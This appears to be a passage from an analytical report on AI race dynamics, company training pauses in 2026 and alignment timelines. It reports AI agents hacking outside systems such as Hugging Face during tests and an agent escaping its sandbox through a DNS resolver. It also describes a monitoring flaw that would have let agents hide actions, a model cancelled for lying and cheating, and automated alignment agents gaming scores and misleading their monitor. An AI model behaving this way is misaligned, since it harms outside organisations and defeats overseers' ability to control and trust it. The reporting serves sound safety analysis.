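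Finally, in Armstrong's model, every unit of safety reduces a team's speed by a full unit. That is too pessimistic if some alignment work also improves the product, as it did with InstructGPT. Suppose half of the safety effort also makes the AI more capable, so that a team's score is *c* − *s*/2. With no information, an enmity of 1 and *μ* equal to 1, the probability of disaster falls from 50% to zero for two teams, and from 80% to 60% for five. The model can't be used to estimate how much of the work needed to align a far more capable system would also make it more capable.

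## What developers and governments did when safety meant delay

In Gan's model, companies in a race refuse to delay for months, even though the delay would make all of them safer. Real companies have faced similar choices since 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up a well-known safety promise while the dangers it addressed were still mostly hypothetical. Then their agents broke into other organisations' computers, and in the summer of 2026 both companies stopped some of their most important training.

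### Two promises that gave way

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, to work out within four years how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over those four years. This amount was fixed, while the company's total was growing fast. If the total doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 figure would be 1.25% of the total by 2027.

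Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up their team, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's share of computing power had never come close to the promised 20%.

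OpenAI broke this promise because it wanted the chips for other things, not because a government or a particular rival forced it to. Leike had said that this kind of pressure affects even a firm with no competitors. Outsiders couldn't hold OpenAI to the 20% because the company had never publicly explained how it would calculate that figure.

Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this promise and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

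Anthropic has a reasonable argument for the change. If a careful company pauses while an equally advanced careless one carries on, the careless one may build the dangerous system first, and the careful one will have less influence over it. But companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, and the new policy no longer requires Anthropic to pause in one. Rivals didn't force Anthropic to rewrite its policy, but whether it will now pause depends on how close they are.

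### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

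OpenAI soon had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that the hacking ability of its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its safety rules. Those rules required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Astra had played no part in the attack, so the company was responding to test results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

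OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not said how much the delays cost. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the model activity it covers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause and partly because the company took extra time over safety. The model began to reach customers in early September.

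OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations while the largest run was on hold, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. It also moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure research environments first. As a result, the company lost less by waiting and could use the time to learn something.

There is some evidence that the work helped. OpenAI built a trap from the hardest exercises in ExploitGym, the test its agents had been taking when they attacked Hugging Face, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. But OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, so the few weeks of delay can't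 explain all of the improvement. OpenAI also designed the trap after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

### The second pause

The new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September, OpenAI was testing an agent that was not supposed to have internet access on a task that involved searching for information. The agent found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and sent questions through it to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company stopped training its most advanced models until it had fixed the gap and tested its defences further.

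This pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems.

After the July attack, OpenAI removed many of the connections that models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as keeping logs and checking passwords. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these remaining services. OpenAI had therefore ended its summer pause with serious faults still undiscovered. It now trains frontier models with no internet access, and intends to continue until it has adequate safeguards.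 This probably makes it harder to train agents for work on the live web, so the restriction will hold back some of OpenAI's work long after the pause.

Outside reviewers found other problems. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research described a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

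OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training more than three weeks earlier. A rival that stopped training when OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, and waited for news before restarting, would have lost 28 days of training, while OpenAI lost 11. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, lags like this make it harder for companies to keep to a shared slowdown.

### The model OpenAI held back

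Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI cancelled the release in late September, after internal tests went badly, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead. Customers waited two to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have appeared.

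The wait doesn't seem to have harmed OpenAI's position much. By the company's account, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) puts the margin at 5.5% and Astra's cost at about a twentieth of Claude's. Astra is also OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of further AI. Its release, which came after OpenAI held back another model, could therefore speed up the race.

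The following day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's approach as "pacing". OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It accepts that its new requirements slow its releases. As described, this is close to alignment-first development, but OpenAI still decides what counts as enough evidence. It also had commercial reasons to decide quickly. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came days before Anthropic was due to go public, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

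### Anthropic's pauses

In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a testing partner mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. At the end of August, it revealed that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had also paused reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments for several weeks.

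By then, most of the reinforcement learning had restarted. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand, and others until Anthropic had improved its automatic monitor, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic was lifting the pause on outside tests, but Gizmodo reported that it had not given a date.

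Anthropic had already assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy from early April, and it let this work take priority over research where necessary. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 specialists to security when it postponed its next pretraining run until January.

Anthropic's filing for its share sale gives a more commercial reason for what may be the same postponement. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the filing describes a delay of more than a month to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) and other secrets from theft. A company that cared nothing about alignment might delay for the same reason, since a rival with stolen weights could catch up quickly. The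 postponement is therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic will give up time for alignment than Amodei's announcement suggests.

In the filing, Anthropic also warns investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Companies use such documents to list almost everything that might go wrong, so the warning doesn't show how large the loss would be. But Anthropic has now told future shareholders that safety can cost them money, and some may press it to delay less.

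Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, compared the two companies' pauses, which came only weeks apart, but each company was responding to its own accidents. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and Anthropic announced its pause after most of the training had restarted. They may have held back at the same time without either knowing how much the other was doing. The pauses fall short of an agreement to hold back together, though they suggest that both companies could tolerate stopping for a few weeks.

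### What rival executives promised

In September, Anthropic renewed its call for a common approach. Altman agreed in his reply to Amodei's essay that "we need to pace the frontier", and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, instead implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported, although he mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security.

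One of Zuckerberg's senior executives has since sounded more worried. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay in which he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the American government's new name for AI.)

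None of these replies included a limit on speed. Altman's promise was the most useful, because evaluators inside both companies could make a later slowdown easier to check, but he could keep it without delaying any model.

### The White House Accord

The companies went a little further on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads of six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or entering other systems unexpectedly. An internal team would check these controls and fix any problems, and an outside auditor would test them. An independent committee of the company's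 board would review the results and make sure the company made the repairs.

The Accord has no means of enforcement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), which adds that some commentators questioned how strict and clear the controls were.

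US officials and companies that had signed the AI accord met on 3 December to set deadlines. By the end of the year, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should announce how it will put its controls into practice. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee should aim to have met, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the accord was signed and six weeks before the deadline for hiring an auditor.

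A board committee that took its duties seriously could still delay a dangerous model. But its members would sit on the board of a company that loses money during the delay, and the Accord would not require competitors to wait too.

Trump has shown no interest in adding such a rule. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology almost completely good but conceded that it had some bad elements and that people had to be careful.

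His administration may also make it harder for companies to agree among themselves to develop AI more slowly. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. He has also warned them not to use safety as an excuse to lobby for rules that shut out competitors. The FTC enforces competition law, so the companies' lawyers would have good reason to worry about such an agreement.

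### Talks with China

The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing was more welcoming of the dialogue than the Global Times had been of Amodei's essay, calling dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

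Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would try to avoid misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and open a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. At the meeting, the presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent announced the agreement on television, but no written statement from the talks included it.

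These steps are useful, but none of them slows AI development. Each government would learn from an incident channel when something had already gone wrong in the other country, but not how advanced the other side's next model was. Each would need to know that before it could trust the other to wait.

### Who can order a delay

The American government can hold back a model. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports that the government lifted restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a dispute of several weeks. The government, rather than the developer, decided to restrict these frontier models. But the restrictions applied to one company's models, and lifting them didn't depend on a public standard that other companies would also have to meet.

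Trump's main scheme for examining models before release, which he ordered in June, is voluntary. California's law on frontier AI is binding, but it mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it doesn't let officials block a training run.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that it sells in Europe. The company could still train the model in America and use it internally. A power over sales would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, since most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

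Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. Representative Lieu's office has publicised a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump opposes much weaker rules than Ansari's, and Amodei's plan for a compulsory wait would face the same opposition.

### What the delays have in common

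| Delay | What prompted it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | Attack on Hugging Face | 2 weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| Slower release of GPT-6 Astra | The attack and Astra's hacking ability | A few weeks |
| OpenAI's second training pause | An agent's escape | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | Internal tests | 2 to 7 weeks before its replacement |
| Pause in Anthropic's riskier training | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks, and longer for some environments |
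| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Security and safety work | At least 6 weeks |

The companies usually delayed a release before the model had harmed the public, but stopped training only after an accident. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had resumed testing despite the warnings. Anthropic's postponed pretraining is the main exception, because Amodei denies that an incident prompted it. Waiting for an accident before stopping training is worrying if the most dangerous behaviour now appears during training, because the company may not get a second chance after a bad enough accident.

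All the delays were short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 120 days after it discovered the July attack, and its two training pauses took up about 25 of those days. A careless company might have taken 95 days without the pauses, so they added roughly 26%. That is about half the minimum extra time that Yudkowsky expects a careful project to need. The comparison is rough, because some work continued during the pauses and the stricter controls kept slowing research afterwards. The pauses mainly gave OpenAI time to repair its security. It would probably have needed longer to find out why its models kept trying to escape and to change their motives.

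None of the delays required competitors to wait. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during OpenAI's September pause, and OpenAI can keep training while Anthropic waits for January. Stopping did not visibly put either company at a disadvantage, but neither stopped long enough to give competitors much opportunity.

The companies behaved better in 2026 than their broken promises suggested they would. No law compelled them, yet they made real sacrifices once they could see the danger. This counts against the claim that developers will never do alignment work unless forced to. It doesn't show that they would wait six months because of a danger they had only predicted, with a rival close behind. Anthropic no longer promises to do so. It now calls for a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing, after admitting that its own pre-release tests had failed to reveal how misaligned its models were.

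## How much time alignment work has

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down for weeks at a time. If a careless project takes three years to build an AI system, Yudkowsky expects a careful project to need at least 18 months more. Whether anyone will have that much time depends on how soon AI takes over AI research, how far ahead the careful company is, and whether AI can also speed up alignment research.

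### When AI might take over AI research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, thinks this could happen very soon. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development a good deal. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

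Their main evidence was an investigation METR carried out inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of their model's forecasts had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

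They projected the trend forward in several ways. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. Extending Anthropic's count of the research tasks it has automated gave late 2027, and extending people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.

Such reports may be unreliable. According to the AI Futures Project, the coding speed-up in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, but the first figure is a median among heavy users and the second is a different kind of average. An experiment by METR found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey for its small sample and framing, and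 concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall risk.

The forecasts have also moved earlier by more than a year in the space of a few months, and they could move back again. A company has an "automated coder" when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo (2026) reported in April that his median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

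In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. But he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He also reports that Christiano, who once leaned towards thinking humanity would muddle through, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

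The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives far later dates. It surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events) in April and May 2026, asking when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The institute's demanding definition requires an AI that is on sale and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times what a person costs.

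The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would be built before 2100. Assuming it was, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. Multiplying the experts' answers gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

Some of the gap between the two groups comes from their definitions. An AI could replace AI researchers years before it could replace every accountant and lawyer, and the panel's AGI counts as reached only once the panel notices and agrees. But AI that can automate all white-collar work is about as demanding a milestone as the panel's AGI, and the two groups still disagree by decades on it.

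The panel's recent record is poor. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

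Predicting test scores is different from predicting how much work AI will do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than in tests. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could handle in practice grew far more slowly from June to October than the fast forecasts predicted. This is the best evidence against a date in 2027. However, Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so his finding and METR's could both be true.

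The fast forecast was published fewer than 14 months before the end of 2027. If it is right, 18 extra months of alignment work would not fit into that time, even if every company had started the day it was published. If the panel is right, researchers have decades, and an 18-month delay is a small part of that time.

### How long a lead lasts

A careful company needs its lead plus the time its rivals wait to at least equal the extra time alignment work takes. If that work adds 18 months, a company with a four-month lead needs its rivals to wait the other 14.

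Going by public releases, even four months would be a long lead. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 about three weeks later, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Each of the later releases came within about two months of the other company's previous one.

Chinese companies are further behind. The AI Futures Project cites an analysis that puts them about seven months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Anyone can download and run many of the best Chinese models, so the most advanced capabilities probably stay with a few companies for roughly seven months. That lead would cover seven of the 18 months, and rivals would have to wait for the other 11. If Amodei got one extra year, the low end of the one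 or two he hopes for, a company with a seven-month lead would have enough time, but one with a four-month lead would still be two months short.

A company's lead can be longer than release dates suggest. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Suppose one company finishes a model in January and tests it until June, while its rival finishes an equally good one in April and also releases it in June. They look level to the public, but the first company was three months ahead. A careful company is likely to test for longer, so release dates will tend to understate its lead in particular.

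Including unreleased models also raises the estimate of how fast Anthropic's AI is improving. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times Anthropic's earlier pace. He adds that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of what might slow the company's research before publication, so outsiders can't judge that part of the evidence.

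Faster research can shrink or widen the leading company's lead. If everyone doubles their pace, work that used to take four months takes two, so a rival four months behind is soon only two months behind. But the leading company may keep the best research AI to itself, in which case it speeds up more than its rivals and its lead grows. It could then do more alignment work without losing its lead than any company can today, but it would also have the most to gain by continuing to advance its AI.

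A short forecast makes the delay easier to cover with a lead only if alignment work gets shorter along with the rest of the project. If a careless project needs one more year, a careful one needs at least six months more than that under Yudkowsky's rule, and a four-month lead covers two-thirds of that minimum. But if alignment work takes 18 months however fast capabilities advance, the careful project needs two and a half years in total.

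### What 18 months behind means

A company that falls behind loses more ground when models are improving quickly. One way to measure this is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*t*/*D*)

In April, Kokotajlo estimated that the time horizon METR measures was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland estimated every 4.5 months. METR's figure for the longer period since 2019 was closer to 7 months. The table shows how much longer the leader's time horizon would be than that of a company a given time behind.

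| Time behind | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Horizon doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 2 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |

Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success when METR measured it in May. A model 18 months ahead of it would manage about 70 hours at the faster rate, or about 18 hours at the slower one. A careful company's model could therefore do a morning's work while its rival's could do roughly two to nine working days' work. Few customers would choose the careful company's model for long projects unless the rival's was obviously unsafe.

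The 70-hour figure is an extrapolation well beyond anything METR has tested, since METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A horizon is how long a person would need for the tasks an AI can do, not how long the AI spends working. METR's tasks are also mostly software problems with answers that a computer can mark.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It also notes that researchers disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards, which can lead to vastly different forecasts. If Naam is right about real work, a company 18 months behind would lose much less than the table implies, and the same slow growth would give it more time to catch up.

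### Research that can't happen all at once

Alignment would take less calendar time if AI did much of the research. How much less depends on how much of the work is serial, meaning that each step has to follow the one before. Other work is parallel, so several researchers can do different parts of it at once. If a project has *S* months of serial work and *P* months of parallel work, and *k* times as many researchers share the parallel part, the project takes

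*S* + *P*/*k*

If the 18 extra months consist of 6 serial and 12 parallel months, ten times as many researchers would finish in 7.2 months, and a hundred times as many in 6.1. No number of researchers could finish in less than 6. With 12 serial and 6 parallel months, ten times as many researchers would still need 12.6 months.

AI can also shorten some serial steps, since an agent may read a paper or write a program in minutes. But if a fault appears only after an agent has been working for a week, finding it takes at least a week. Researchers also can't test whether a training method still works on the next generation of models until that generation exists.

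Capability research has serial steps too. Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, allows for steps nobody has thought of by assuming, in a quarter of his simulations, that AI needs at least six months to get from replacing programmers to matching top experts at almost everything.

Carlsmith sees automated alignment research as one of the main reasons for hope, because human alignment researchers are too few and too slow. He thinks even people who expect alignment to be difficult should find a serious effort to make these automated researchers safe worthwhile.

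### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* asked whether models that help build their successors could give alignment researchers the same kind of help. A larger experiment followed in August, in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of misconduct, including deception, flattery, giving in to jailbreaks and hiding uncertainty, and for each they picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve.

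Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, and train the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result. The agents shared their results on a forum so they could build on one another's work.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model did the right thing 40% of the time and training raised this to 70%, the method scored 50%. Each problem had three to five tests, and a method that failed to improve on even one of them scored zero for that problem. Agents could not see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers kept one test for each problem secret from them.

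The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on the secret test. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large, which were still much smaller than frontier models.

The improvement may have had a substantial alignment tax. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their tests were too small to detect most losses of less than about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow exact instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but the consistent decline across all ten probably isn't.

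For comparison, 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year spent up to eight hours each devising methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't affect their performance.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The agents tried about 150 methods per problem and kept the best, while the people submitted an idea and could not improve it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people's ideas closed 20% on average, but the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Most researchers would do better with 150 attempts. However, an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150, so a company can far more easily afford 150 attempts by an agent.

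Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a frontier company would need. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit. The finished Opus 4.8 had closed 72%.

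The result is striking for less than three days' work, but Sonnet 5 was searching for a high score on the same audit used for the comparison. The early model had also already received some training related to alignment. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through the long reinforcement learning that usually follows, during which OpenAI's models learned some of the cheating that led to the Hugging Face attack.

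### Checking the work

These experiments worked because the problems came with tests. If an agent claims to have made a model less deceptive, a program can test the model with questions and count its lies. Much of alignment research has no such test. An agent might propose a theory of why a model's motives will stay the same as it becomes more capable, and a person would have to judge whether the argument was right. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that automated researchers are dangerous on such tasks because flawed human judgement can let their errors through.

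People could use other AIs to check the work, but they would first need to trust them. If the AI researcher and the AI checker came from the same model family, they might share a blind spot or, at worst, a goal. A company would then need AI that was already fairly well aligned before it could safely use it for further alignment work. Carlsmith's hope depends on getting past this stage with AI that can help but can't yet do great damage.

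The need to check results also limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose checking takes a fifth of the time in a research project, and AI does everything else ten times faster. If people still do the checking, the project takes 28% as long as before, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did everything else a hundred times faster, the project would be nearly 5 times as fast, and no AI could make it more than 5 times as fast without taking over the checking.

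In the August experiment, an AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best came from cheating. However, the monitor was the same model as the agents, and Anthropic says the monitor relied on the agents revealing their misconduct in their reasoning, which later models may not do.

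An automated researcher also can't work on a fault that nobody has thought to test for. Anthropic's pre-release audits missed the severe misalignment behind its models' break-ins, and the company has since added tests for it, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. Agents could now try hundreds of ways to improve the results of these tests, which they couldn't have done before the break-ins.

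### Which research speeds up more

AI that speeds up alignment research will usually speed up capability research too. In the earlier example, the extra time is 18 months and the lead is four months. If AI doubles the pace of capability research for every company, the lead shrinks to two months. How much alignment work can be done in those two months depends on how much AI speeds up alignment research.

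| Speed of alignment research | Extra time | Share covered by the lead |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 months | 11% |
| 1.5 times faster | 12 months | 17% |
| 2 times faster | 9 months | 22% |
| 4 times faster | 4.5 months | 44% |

If automation doubles the speed of both alignment and capabilities research, the careful company's lead still covers 22% of the extra time alignment takes. For the lead to cover all of that time, alignment research would have to become nine times faster while capabilities research only doubled in speed. Automation therefore helps the careful company only if it speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research.

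Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their own agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour on one chip, but harder faults may show up only when an agent works for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. For example, a company can tell within hours whether a new model writes better code, but it may need months to find out whether the model would deceive it about something important.

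But a company can choose what its AIs work on. Amodei's proposed waiting period would give alignment research the better tools for 60 to 90 days in each generation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research also helps rivals keep to a slower pace.

Misalignment may also slow capability research. Halstead thinks it plausible that alignment, along with good judgement about what is true, will become the obstacle to replacing human programmers. An agent that fakes its results is not much use as a researcher, so a company that neglected alignment could be getting less useful work from its AIs than it thought. This would hold back careless companies, at least until they learned to remove the faults that hurt their own research. They would have less reason to remove a fault that stayed hidden until the AI was much more powerful.

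Waiting becomes more valuable if AI can do alignment research. If AI doubled the speed of that research, a one-year agreement not to advance capabilities would allow two years' worth of work, more than the 18 months of extra work needed in the example. People would have to be able to trust the AI's research, and a company might spend much of the year establishing that they could.

METR's estimate from inside Anthropic covers general progress in AI, and the August experiment covers only faults with ready-made tests, so neither shows how much AI has sped up alignment research as a whole. A company could measure this by timing searches for planted flaws with and without AI agents. If the agents halved both the time needed to find a flaw and the time needed to build the next model, alignment would still not be catching up.
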